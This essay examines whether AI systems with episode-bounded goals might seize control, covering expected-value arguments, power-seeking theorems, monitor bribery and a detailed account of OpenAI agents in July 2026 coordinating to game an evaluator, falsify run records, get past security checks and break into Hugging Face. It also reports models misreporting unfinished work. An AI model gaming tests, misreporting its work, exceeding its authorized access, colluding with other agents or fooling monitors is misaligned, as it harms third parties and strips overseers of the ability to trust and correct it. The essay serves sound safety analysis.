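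The calculation also treats a failed attempt as no worse than a failed task. If overseers impose a penalty of *d* before the episode ends, an attempt pays only when

*p* − (1 − *p*)*d* > *h*.

Punishment is least effective against the AIs most likely to succeed at seizing control. On the impossible task, a penalty of just over 0.03 removes the incentive. For the superhuman AI, the penalty would have to be more than 9, or nine times the full reward, because the AI expects to incur it only once in a thousand attempts.

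Capping the reward at 1 also makes a large difference. Suppose an AI in control could set its reward to any number, and valued rewards in proportion to their size. If it could give itself a reward of 1,000, even the AI with the ordinary task would try to seize control when its chance of success was just under one in a thousand.

The values of *h* and *p* are also not fixed for a given AI. Developers can raise *h* by guaranteeing a reward, and a short episode lowers *p*. The AI also acts on its own estimate of *p*, so an overconfident AI might launch a hopeless coup, and one that suspected a trap might pass up a real opportunity.

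The largest simplification may be that the AI wants only reward. In the superhuman case, any reluctance to disempower people that was worth more than 0.009 of the reward would stop it. Cotra isn't much reassured by the possibility that AIs might have moral scruples. She thinks Alex might try to limit the collateral damage of a takeover, but that letting people stay fully in control would require something more like Stockholm syndrome, because they would have near-absolute control over Alex and wouldn't share its values. But her reply concerns an AI with substantial interests of its own, and an AI that wanted only a good score, apart from a mild dislike of hurting people, would have much less to resent.

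### What theorems about power imply for short horizons

The calculation concerns one goal, reward. A group of mathematical results addresses whether *most* goals would lead an agent to seek power. If those results held for agents with short horizons, an AI's exact goal within its episode would matter less.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, study agents that move among a finite number of states. A reward function *R* gives each state a number, and the discount rate γ again shrinks later rewards. At γ = 0 the agent cares only about the next state, and near 1 it looks far ahead. The agent's power in state *s* is

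Power(*s*, γ) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)],

where *V*\* is the total discounted reward the agent can get by acting optimally from *s*, and E is the average over the reward functions it might have. Subtracting *R*(*s*) excludes the reward for where the agent already is, and the factor in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Power in this sense is the ability to achieve a range of goals. It need not be power over anyone.

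In their main example, an agent can go left, go right or shut down permanently. On the right, it eventually reaches two states and can remain in either. On the left, it also reaches two, but can remain in only one because it must return from the other on the next step. The right side therefore offers a copy of everything on the left and something more. For any reward function that makes going left better, swapping the rewards of the corresponding states produces one that makes going right better. Across all the ways of distributing the same rewards among the states, going right is therefore optimal at least as often as going left.

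When γ = 0 and each state's reward is an independent draw from the same distribution, this advantage disappears, because left and right are equally likely to offer the better next reward. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent that has settled on the right has a power of 2/3 at every discount rate. For an agent on the left, power rises from about 0.58 when γ is close to 1 to 0.61 when γ is 0.5, and to 2/3 when γ is close to 0. The extra option on the right doesn't help an agent that doesn't look far enough ahead to use it. Shutdown remains worse than either, with a power of 1/2, because an agent that can choose between two next states is better off than one with no choice, however short its horizon.

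The theorems show that even short-sighted agents can tend to seek power. When one option contains a copy of another plus something useful, this tendency holds for any discount factor γ strictly between 0 and 1, but few real environments have such exact symmetry. The more widely applicable theorem, which implies that agents tend to avoid shutdown, is about agents that maximize their average reward over unlimited time. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, an agent that lets a ghost catch it is stuck with one final screen, whereas staying alive keeps thousands of possibilities open, so most reward functions favour survival.

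Turner and colleagues also show that an action that strictly increases power at γ = 1 does so when γ is close enough to 1. They only conjecture that such far-sighted agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, and say they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers anyone else. An episode reward-seeker falls outside the theorem about average reward. It might resist a shutdown halfway through the episode to avoid losing the rest of its reward, but after the last step it has no options left worth protecting.

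Later work relaxes other assumptions. Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the results to agents that don't act optimally, if changing their parameters can redirect them towards different outcomes. Krakovna and Kramar's *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) considers only goals that fit an agent's behaviour in training. Under simplifying assumptions, each such goal that favours shutdown in a new situation has *n* counterparts that favour avoiding it, so a fraction *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals (90% if *n* is nine) lead the agent to avoid shutdown. Each counterpart is made by swapping the rewards for shutdown and for a state the agent can reach and revisit, so this proof also concerns agents that look more than one step ahead.

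### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that theorems of this kind fall well short of showing that AIs would disempower humanity. An agent can find power useful for a goal without being willing to do anything to get it. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An argument for catastrophe has to show that AIs would pursue so much power that humanity would permanently lose control if they succeeded.

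Proving that agents avoid shutdown doesn't show that one episode's reward would motivate an AI to seize control. An AI already trying to disempower people would probably resist being switched off, but that gives no reason to think it would try to disempower them in the first place. And if power is just the ability to achieve one's goals, an AI could seek it for a benign purpose, such as saving whales.

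Thorstad also imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of connected states that an agent can never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the same mathematics implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either developers can remove the danger by telling AIs about Dreamland, or a sensible agent would see that all these states are much the same as shutdown, in which case the number of available states was never a good guide to what the agent would do.

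His most basic objection is that rearranging an agent's rewards reveals little about the rewards it will actually have. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If the numbers were swapped, he would rather rob her, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have turned out that way. Training similarly makes some goals far more likely than others. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they think it may be hard to find one that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking.

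These objections seriously weaken the theorems as evidence about real AIs. They weaken the one-shot argument less, because it supposes that an AI wants reward and asks how it could best secure it. The bank robbery is more relevant to that argument, since even a weak competing concern could outweigh a gain of 0.009. But Thorstad offers little direct evidence that AIs have such concerns. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. A model gives up no reward by refusing a hypothetical, so the answer is a poor guide to what a model would do when restraint meant losing its reward.

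### Whether the damage would last

People might regain control once the episode was over. Once its reward is final, an episode reward-seeker has no reason to object to being switched off, or to repair its defences if people break in. A schemer would have to keep people out for as long as its plans required.

A brief takeover may also need only mild measures. An AI that needs to keep people away from a database for an hour could lock their accounts or cut a network connection, and a technician could reverse either by the next morning. Anything more drastic would take time the AI doesn't have and might provoke a stronger response.

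An AI that doesn't care about power after the episode doesn't care about damage after it either. Suppose that cutting a connection would give it a 99.8% chance of securing its reward, and wrecking a power station would give it a 99.9% chance. If it wants only reward, it will wreck the power station. Cotra mentions drugs, brain surgery and killing less gullible people as ways a powerful AI might control what humans believe about its work. An AI could do some of these things within an episode, and any deaths would be permanent even if it lost interest a minute later.

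People may also be unable to run what the AI leaves intact. By the time of the coup in Cotra's story, copies of Alex have written almost all the data centre's code and designed almost all its hardware. Even if the copies behind the coup stopped resisting, the staff might need other copies to operate the data centre. Each of those would begin a new episode with its own reward to secure and overseers already in a weak position, so a series of short-lived goals could keep people out of power for a long time. The takeover could also end quickly, because a copy with an easy task might find that returning control was the simplest way to earn its reward.

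The episode may not have a fixed end, either. Cotra allows episodes to vary in length, as games of chess do. An AI that earns some reward at every step and can influence when the episode stops has a reason to keep it going. The possibility that its reward will be revised, like the possibility of a later audit, can also give it a reason to hold people off for longer. Developers could remove both reasons by setting a firm deadline and making the reward final then.

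Even then, the harm would depend on who could interfere before the deadline. If only a few engineers could change the reward in time, the AI would need to stop only them, and the company would probably recover. If a government could cut the power or bomb the data centre, the AI would have to disable that government's ability to respond, and even an hour of fighting on that scale could do irreparable damage.

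## How bounded goals could lead to catastrophe without the AI seeking control

An AI can also contribute to a catastrophe without trying to take control. In *Alex Mallen's Shortform*, Mallen writes that researchers around him have focused somewhat too much on schemers and deception. He thinks they have neglected an older argument that large-scale optimization for results tends to produce misaligned AI, whatever the details.

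Redwood Research describes two ways an AI that wants only reward could help cause a disaster it has no interest in. It may do safety research that only looks good, or it may exchange its help for reward from someone who wants control. In both cases, another party usually ends up in control, such as a later AI or whoever received the help. The AI's goals might also grow during use, depending largely on what it can remember.

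### Work that only looks good

Redwood Research calls the first problem "Potemkin work", after the sham villages with impressive fronts. An AI that wants a high score has a reason to do well only on what its evaluator might check. If it tries hard enough to pass those checks, they stop being a reliable measure of the work's quality.

This affects safety research more than capability research, meaning work that makes AIs more able. In much capability research, tests can expose poor work. Someone changes the training method, trains a model and sees whether it scores higher on tests that bear some relation to real use. Safety research often lacks such a test. Experts may disagree about whether an argument for a model's safety holds up, and judging the argument may be almost as hard as producing it. The same AI will therefore tend to speed up capability research more than safety research. Redwood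 Research thinks AIs could accelerate capability research enormously, well past the point of full automation, and still be too sloppy to accelerate safety research by much.

The shortfall becomes dangerous when people rely on the work. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt expects developers to hand almost all safety research to AIs, probably in a great hurry, once the AIs are capable enough. Each generation of AIs would then have to make sure the next could be trusted, a confusing task that is hard to check. He thinks getting the chance of a takeover by vastly superhuman AI below even 30% would require a great deal of new research that people could not effectively judge.

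Sloppiness also increases risk in a less obvious way, by making a model less useful than its ability would allow. Developers then need a more capable model to get the same amount of help, and that model is riskier because the danger a model poses depends mostly on its general ability.

### A safety report that passes review

Suppose a company wants to know whether the monitor it uses to flag sabotage is good enough to watch its next model. The company asks a reward-seeking AI to find out, and will score the report on the day it arrives.

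1. The AI has a language model write 1,000 examples of sabotage. The monitor catches 970 of them, so the AI reports a detection rate of 97%.
2. A reviewer reruns the code, gets the same figure and confirms that none of the examples appeared in the monitor's training data.
3. The reviewer approves the report, and the company puts the next model to work.

But the same language model also wrote the monitor's training examples, and the new test examples closely resemble them. The monitor would catch only 40% of the sabotage that the next model could devise. If that model makes ten independent attempts, the chance that the monitor will catch them all is about 1 in 10,000, rather than the 74% that the reported rate implies.

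The AI may have known that a harder test was possible. Say it expects a mark of 0.6 if it runs that test and reports the poor result. If it leaves the test out, the reviewer has a one in ten chance of noticing, and the AI expects a mark of 0.3 if the reviewer notices and 0.9 otherwise. Its expected mark is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84, which is higher than 0.6, so it leaves the test out. It doesn't care what the next model does, because its own episode will be over. But an AI that had never thought of the harder test would have written the same report and put the company in the same danger.

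If the AI had instead reported a way to cut training costs by 20% and it didn't work, the company would have found out from its next bill.

### Evidence from models in use

Greenblatt describes in detail how current models play down problems in their work, drawing mainly on his own experience with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. He gave them large, difficult or hard-to-check tasks and often left them to run unattended for long periods. He chose the tasks for his own purposes, not as part of a controlled study, and his work changed around the time Opus 4.6 came out, which makes the two models hard to compare.

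For one small research project, he asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a paper on the "reversal curse", language models' tendency to miss that B is A after learning that "A is B". The model often skipped substantial parts of the project without saying so. In another case, he asked it to restructure a program so that users could interrupt it at various points. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions, but the program kept using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they ran had not changed. In its summary, the model described this as an "additive approach".

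The models usually admitted such omissions as soon as he asked whether they had finished. He saw very misleading accounts and invented excuses, such as time limits that didn't exist, but no direct lies that were obviously intentional. He also set up a check that let a model stop only after declaring a list of steps complete, and it sometimes declared this when it was plainly false.

Having a second AI review the work helped, but the first AI's write-up sometimes persuaded the reviewer that a failed task had succeeded. This occasionally happened even when Greenblatt had told the reviewer exactly what kind of cheating to look for. Attempts that cheated tended to look better even though they achieved less, so a reviewer's verdict could be a poor guide to progress. Greenblatt also designed instructions and checks for particular problems, which resolved about 80% of one problem and about 50% of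 another.

Greenblatt gives few figures for how often the models cheated. Opus 4.6 cheated well over half the time on some kinds of very hard tasks that couldn't be cleanly graded automatically. He also cites a rate of about 20% for a later Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, on impossible tasks when the instructions clearly forbade cheating. Neither figure is a good estimate for ordinary work. He expects much less trouble in typical programming with a person closely involved, and other users told him that OpenAI's coding agent Codex oversold its work less.

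The problems were worst on difficult tasks that were hard to check, and much safety research consists of such tasks. That pattern is more informative than the rates. Greenblatt thinks the problems have probably harmed safety work only modestly more than capability work so far. He estimated about a 70% chance that these particular problems would shrink greatly within a year and about a 45% chance that they would virtually disappear. But he thought similar ones were very likely to persist on the tasks that are hardest to check.

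### Motive, skill and delay

None of this shows that the models want reward. Redwood Research points out that an AI might do poor work in these areas because training gave it little useful feedback there, or because it doesn't try very hard. Greenblatt suspects a mix of habits that training rewarded and something like motivated reasoning, and doesn't think the models were deliberately sabotaging their work. One reply to *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* maintains that current AIs don't actively model the training process to choose whatever earns a high reward. The models' quick admissions suggest that lack of skill isn't the whole explanation, but a model may notice an omission only when someone asks about it.

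Developers might learn more by telling an AI about a new, stricter check. A fitness-seeker that believes them should improve quickly because it only has to revise its idea of what earns reward, while an AI that lacks the necessary skill would need practice.

Whether an AI exploits its overseers deliberately matters for choosing a remedy, but Potemkin work can lead to catastrophe either way. A desire for reward makes the problem harder to fix, because each time reviewers add a check, the AI can put less effort into whatever remains unchecked. But if reviewers can't tell good safety research from bad, they may rely on bad research even from an AI that means well.

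Sloppy work might also do some good by delaying more dangerous AIs, because the abilities that AIs need for hard-to-check research may be the same ones that would set off very rapid AI progress. Redwood Research accepts that the delay could be worthwhile if people use it to do the necessary safety research themselves and if its benefits outweigh the harm from a generally worse-informed society. The delay would be worth much less to a company that plans to have AIs do that research.

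The delay may not last. Companies have a strong commercial reason to fix whatever slows capability research, and they could do so without improving safety research much. For example, they could collect better training data for capability tasks that are easy to verify. They could also have AIs optimize easily measured results so hard that sloppiness elsewhere no longer slowed progress. AI development would then speed up again while the safety work stayed poor.

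### Buying an AI that wants little

If developers can satisfy an AI with small rewards, so can other people. Redwood Research compares a reward-motivated AI to a hungry dog, which works for its trainer as long as that seems the best way to get food, but is much less helpful when it knows where food has been spilled. The AI's rewards might come from a person trying to seize power or from another AI with larger ambitions. A single ambitious copy of a model might recruit other copies that care only about their own reward, perhaps through messages that people can't read.

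Consider an AI that monitors another for sabotage. It expects a reward of *r* if it reports an attack. If it keeps quiet and the attack fails, it expects a lower reward, *s*, because developers may discover what it let through. The attacker promises to set the monitor's reward to 1, the maximum, before the episode ends if the attack succeeds. Let *p* be the probability of success if the monitor keeps quiet. A monitor that believes the promise does better by keeping quiet when

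*p* + (1 − *p*)*s* > *r*,

which is the same as

*p* > (*r* − *s*)/(1 − *s*).

Suppose *r* is 0.9. If the attack is so blatant that *s* is only 0.5, it needs more than an 80% chance of success to win the monitor over. If the attack is so subtle that developers would rarely recognize it even afterwards, *s* might be 0.88, and a chance of about 17% is enough. So the harder an attack is to recognize, the lower the chance of success needed to win an AI's help. Developers could remove the temptation by guaranteeing full reward for reporting an attack, since an uncertain promise can't be worth more than a certain reward of 1. But they could keep that guarantee only if they could tell real attacks from false alarms.

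Redwood Research thinks such promises would probably be credible once the attacker looked capable of taking over, because rewarding the monitor would take almost none of its resources. That leaves the attacker little reason to break its promise, but doesn't itself give it a reason to keep it. An attacker that still needed help from other AIs would want a reputation for keeping its promises, but one that had already taken over might not bother to reward the monitor.

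A monitor that takes the bribe is deliberately exploiting its overseers. But an attacker may not need to bribe it. A false explanation might persuade the monitor that the attack is harmless, much as misleading write-ups persuaded Greenblatt's reviewers, and this could work even on a monitor with no interest in reward. A bribe becomes useful when the monitor recognizes the attack.

### Rewards from whoever ends up in power

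An AI might even change sides without hearing from anyone. Redwood Research considers this plausible, though quite uncertain. The idea is that an AI doing high-stakes work might reason in three steps:

1. Whoever ends up in power will be able to reward AIs for having helped.
2. This will be very cheap, so the winner will probably spend at least something on it.
3. The developers may not be the winner, so it may pay to help whoever is.

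The winner could find the AI's old actions in the records and assign them a high reward. It could also simulate the AI's present situation many times and reward the simulated copies that help. Suppose an AI believes there will be 99 simulated copies for each original and cannot tell which it is. It may conclude that it is 99% likely to be a simulation and do whatever it thinks the simulators would reward. If the original reasons the same way, it will betray its developers in the real world.

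One objection is that an AI that responds to distant rewards no longer has a goal that ends with its current episode. The essay *Secret loyalties likely raise remote-influenceability* lists caring about reward beyond the current episode as one of the conditions for responding to distant rewards. Redwood Research classed such AIs as schemers when it first compared the types of fitness-seeker, but later discussed them as a danger of fitness-seeking.

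The objection is sound if the reward arrives years later. It is less convincing for simulations, because a simulated copy could receive its reward before its own episode ended, and an AI with a strictly bounded goal could respond to that possibility. But it would have to take the possibility seriously, guess who was running the simulation, and work out what they wanted. Rival parties might also want opposite things. Training would tend to remove this behavior only where it reduced the AI's reward.

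Actual reward-seekers may not have such strictly bounded goals. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward* tentatively gives a 55% chance that a reward-seeking AI in the near future would care only about the current episode, and a 45% chance that it would also want reward in other episodes. The essay regards AIs of the second kind as essentially schemers. If those estimates are roughly right, distant rewards could be a practical problem, but mostly because of AIs whose goals aren't bounded, so the problem is weak evidence that bounded goals are dangerous.

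A hostile government or company that secretly trained an AI to serve its interests might make the AI more responsive to distant rewards. The essay on secret loyalties argues that the AI could learn a general habit of looking for outside parties that might reward it. Developers who found and removed the AI's loyalty to one party might leave that habit in place. The essay concedes that nobody has yet demonstrated the broad kind of loyalty this argument concerns.

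Redwood Research's main remedy is again to satisfy the AI's wants using few resources, so that the AI prefers its developers to stay in control. Redwood also considers giving monitoring AIs false beliefs about who will end up in control, but expects this to have bad side effects.

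## What OpenAI's agents did in July 2026

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents run by OpenAI took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had set them a security test, and most of them were trying to find out how to get a passing score. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Until then, the dispute over bounded goals had rested mainly on arguments, small experiments and invented figures. The incident added evidence of what a large group of capable agents did when a passing score seemed out of reach. Some of them risked their own chance of passing to help others, which an episode reward-seeker would not be expected to do.

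OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) on 26 August, along with a longer technical report. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the same day, is an account based on the agents' messages and recorded reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research.

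### A test with impossible tasks

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well an AI can attack software. Each agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a secret string, called a flag, which it submits as proof. The test's developers estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken through the specified flaw. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model.

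OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of runs on 7 July. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it left off some of the safeguards it uses for customers. Many agents could keep working for days. Each was supposed to work alone and without the internet, but they could all use the same internal service for installing software.

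Agents had misused that service before. In May, during training, an agent with a missing file used the service to leave a note asking other agents for a copy. Others found such notes and added their own, and by the end of the month some had reached the internet through the service. In late June they gained administrator control of it. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in May, and an alert in June led staff to the ExploitGym runs, but they decided they didn't need to stop the runs. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages. The people leading the response hadn't understood that agents were using the service to talk to each other.

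### From a request for help to a break-in

Late on 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help where other agents could see it. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and many expressed excitement at finding other agents.

The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without attacking the program. But after reading the published description of the test, they believed the evaluator would also examine a record of each run and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified flaw. An agent that had merely seen the calculated flag thought its chances of passing were ruined, because the record would show that it had seen the flag. The agents described an agent in this position as "poisoned".

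OpenAI's evaluator made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the calculated flags. Instead, they spent days trying to defeat the nonexistent check, and OpenAI found that this work did not improve their scores.

About ten hours after the first request, a second agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget. The first agent gave it a file of notes, and the second began assigning work to hundreds of others. The agents tried to replace impossible programs with easier ones, falsify the records of their runs and interfere with the evaluator. By 13 July they had built easier programs but, as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, had not got the test to use them. They did falsify parts of at least 96 records, about 7% of those examined, although every case found was a small trial.

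The agents became interested in Hugging Face because they hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs stored there would reveal how the evaluator worked. On 10 July, one agent found and shared working login details that were publicly exposed. The next day, agents used these details and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to gain control of some of its servers. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the channel during this period took part. According to OpenAI, agents ran their own commands on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

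Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment. The investigators don't know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. By then about 1,200 agents had used the channel and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

Other agents then turned to OpenAI's own research systems. Some of them were copies of a different unreleased model and used material that earlier agents had left behind. On 19 July, agents gained administrator access to a group of research computers. An alert that day prompted the investigation that led OpenAI to link its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face.

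### What the investigators could and couldn't see

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI limited their work to events between 26 June and 13 July, so they did not study the training runs in May or the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. They also did not examine how the behaviour arose or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. They had no access to the research model. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, but they state that they disclose any other removal that was important to their conclusions.

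They had about 1,300 records of individual runs, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. Nobody could read all this in six days, so they had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, do most of the analysis. They used about $400,000 worth of free access from OpenAI. The model made errors that they didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose record it was reading. They didn't catch it lying, but weren't confident they would have noticed if it had lied.

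The investigators also disclose that they wanted companies to keep inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. The order of events is fairly certain because the messages survive and OpenAI's account largely agrees, but claims about how many agents had a particular motive are much less certain.

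### What the agents were after

The analysis of motives covered 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when recruitment peaked. GPT-5.6 Sol labelled the motives it found in each agent's recorded reasoning, and an agent could have several.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the evaluator, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other runs | 89 |
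| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

When asked for each agent's main reason, the model classified around 60% as seeking information about the evaluator and roughly 30% as seeking solutions or other agents' records. Wijk and colleagues conclude that most agents were trying to learn how to trick the evaluator, but OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues' account fits better with the fact that many agents already had the flag and were sure that no legitimate solution existed. But the categories overlap, because an agent might want another run's record either to find a solution or to learn how to trick the evaluator. In both accounts, the agents wanted a passing score.

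*Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack* (Leech and Fraser, 2026) interprets the figure of 66 as showing that two-thirds of the new attackers were seeking power. The label doesn't support a claim that strong. An agent that wants login details to find out about its evaluator seeks power in the weak sense that almost any attacker does. The figure doesn't show that the agent wanted access for its own sake, or for use after its run.

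The strongest evidence of what drove the agents may be the tasks they were given. Of the tasks they discussed on the channel, 93% came from the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, so a task from that group was about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700. Time may explain part of the difference, since an agent that solves its task can stop, while one that is stuck has longer to come across the channel. Even so, one would expect this pattern from agents that cheat when honest work offers them almost nothing.

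The agents generally knew that they were exceeding their instructions. One noted that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, but continued because the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. Leech and Fraser estimate that around 50 agents declined to join. One of these called the attack "clearly unethical".

### Agents that risked their own runs

Much of the group's progress depended on agents that took part in experiments likely to wreck their own runs. In one, the agent had to disable the program it was supposed to attack, hoping that an easier one would replace it. If that didn't happen, the agent could not get the original back. Other agents left behind small programs to report on the evaluator after the agents had submitted their answers and stopped running. These programs could interfere with scoring, and any information they sent would arrive too late to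 help the agent that left them.

Several of the volunteers thought they had little to lose. One promised to disable its program and then tried to put this off for two hours. Another agent told the volunteer that it was poisoned anyway and that the result could save hundreds. The volunteer noted a gut feeling against throwing away its remaining budget, but apparently went ahead. A second volunteer still had a very large budget and considered whether sacrificing now would forfeit its chance. It decided that its prospects might already be close to zero.

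A made-up example shows how little concern for others such a sacrifice can require. Suppose an agent thinks it has a 2% chance of passing. A risky experiment would end that chance but raise the chances of 200 other agents by one percentage point each. The agent would lose 0.02 expected passes, and the others would gain 2 in total, so it should volunteer if it values another agent's pass at more than 1% of its own. If its chance of passing were 80%, it would have to value another's pass at more than 40% of its own.

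The agent that first suggested leaving programs behind to report on the evaluator behaved as we would expect from this example. It prepared one for its own run, but estimated that a more ambitious version had more than a 10% chance, perhaps more than 20%, of spoiling its result. It saw little to gain and deleted the program minutes before submitting its answer.

Sacrifices that lost the agents little are still a problem for the view that they sought only reward within the episode. An agent like that, if certain to score zero, would be indifferent to helping, but many were eager to help. Some shared discoveries or looked into other agents' problems when they saw no benefit to their own task. The agents seem to have wanted a score and also to have had some other tendency that led them to help. That tendency could be weak, because most of the clear examples involve agents that had nearly given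 up on their own success.

### Why they cooperated

OpenAI attributes the unauthorized communication to its training. It trains some models to divide a task among several agents, which communicate through a messaging tool. In rare cases, agents without that tool found another way to communicate, and OpenAI believes they were generalizing from training in which collaboration had been rewarded. Training then reinforced the new behaviour. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs that produced the research model, it found that the overall rate of unauthorized communication had stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply.

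This plausibly explains why the agents looked for one another and cooperated so readily, but it is less clear why they would give up their own scores. OpenAI may have sometimes rewarded a group of agents jointly. The group's work would then have formed a single episode, and an agent that risked its own part to help the rest might have earned more reward. In July it would have been repeating a habit that no longer benefited it, because each agent now had its own score. Outsiders can't check this because OpenAI had some details of the model's training removed from the independent report.

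OpenAI's other explanation is that agents adopted goals from their peers. One agent hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions covered only the program in the test. Another agent then wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorization and continued. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* warns that bad goals picked up this way could spread through many instances at once, and that groups of rogue agents may tend towards ambitious goals.

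But obedience can't be the whole explanation. The first agents to leave programs behind to report on the evaluator did so after one of them suggested it, before any coordinator took charge of the project. Some described it as altruistic. The later, more demanding experiments relied much more on recruiters, assignments and pressure to keep promises. Both a learned habit of helping and a readiness to take orders probably contributed.

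The agents were not fully united. They overwrote one another's work, ignored requests to pause and sometimes impersonated each other by accident. Toward the end, at least 19 of them began signing their messages digitally so that others could tell who had sent each one.

### Whom they tried to deceive

At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in falsifying the records of their runs. In the cases the investigators examined, the agents were trying to fool the automated evaluator, not people. They also devised ways around automated security checks that blocked their next step. Searches of the records found only rare, weak signs that agents tried to avoid human notice, such as by giving harmful files at Hugging Face bland, misleading descriptions.

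This doesn't look much like scheming. A schemer would care most about what people might discover, so it would be unlikely to reveal its hacking ability in a noisy attack on another company for the sake of one test. It would also have reason to keep its plans out of its written reasoning, whereas these agents wrote openly about cheating. However, a grader with full access to their records could have seen that too.

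Caution is warranted because a falsified record misleads a human reader as well as an evaluator, and searches by an unreliable AI would be most likely to miss careful deception. The two accounts also differ on how far the falsification got. OpenAI reports that it saw no attempt succeed in changing the logs its graders and monitors rely on, but the investigators found falsified commands in the records that OpenAI gave them. These statements could both be true if they refer to different sets of records, and it would be worth knowing whether they do.

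### What the three positions got right

People who think bounded goals limit the damage an AI can do expect agents with such goals to misbehave early and visibly, as these did. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", paused some training and put its largest planned training run on hold. The agents also showed limited interest in power that didn't help them pass. The agent that had assigned much of the work hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the program it had to attack. It seemed to lose interest when others found no sign of this, although an agent with long-term ambitions might have valued the access for later use.

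OpenAI had a system for monitoring models' written reasoning but wasn't running it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

None of the agents tried to alert a person, and the investigators found only three to six that considered it. One decided that reporting exposed login details wasn't its task, and others saw no easy way to report anything. This is evidence against the hope that separate instances would expose each other, because it suggests that agents that recognize wrongdoing won't necessarily report it unprompted. It isn't a fair test of rewarding one AI for monitoring another, because nobody had offered these agents a reward for reporting.

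The incident partly supports the view that the reward from one episode is enough to motivate an AI to seize control. The agents took over another company's computers for the sake of a test score. They didn't try to take power away from people, and nothing suggests that they were close to being able to. But their reason for going so far fits the one-shot calculation, in which an AI takes more drastic measures when it expects overseers to catch a simple cheat. The agents had a simple cheat that would have worked, but they rejected it because they believed the check was stricter than it was. Many had no honest way to pass, so this belief led them to cheat more ambitiously.

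The agents' behavior is also evidence for the indirect routes to catastrophe. They were trying to stage successes that would look legitimate to an evaluator, which is a crude version of safety work that only looks good. They were also easier to recruit than an AI that has to be bribed, because an ambitious agent could have gotten help from many of them by asking, or by telling them that helping was good for the group.

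### More than halfway to a takeover?

Cotra, whose 2022 essay had imagined an AI called Alex seizing control of its reward, wrote afterwards that the attack was far more severe than she had expected when the investigation began. Compared with the cheating known six months earlier, it felt to her "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" because of its scale, the cooperation between agents, the ambition and length of their projects, and their willingness to deceive. She argued that another jump of that size could motivate agents to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company, and she thought frontier agents would probably be able to do this within six months.

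In her account, the hidden copies could then recruit newer and more capable models, weaken the company's monitoring and gradually gain control of its AI development. By then, governments and armed forces might depend on the company's systems. She also doubted that another warning this clear would come in time, because later agents could be better at hiding what they had done.

No agreed scale exists for measuring half a takeover, so the figure is best read as an expression of alarm. Her comparison of abilities is more persuasive than her account of motives. The agents kept a complicated project going for days and passed it from one run to the next, which people who expected isolated agents with small ambitions had little reason to predict. But a hidden deployment would have to serve something the agents in it wanted. In July the agents wanted to pass ExploitGym, and an agent with that goal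 would need a hidden deployment only while its score was in doubt.

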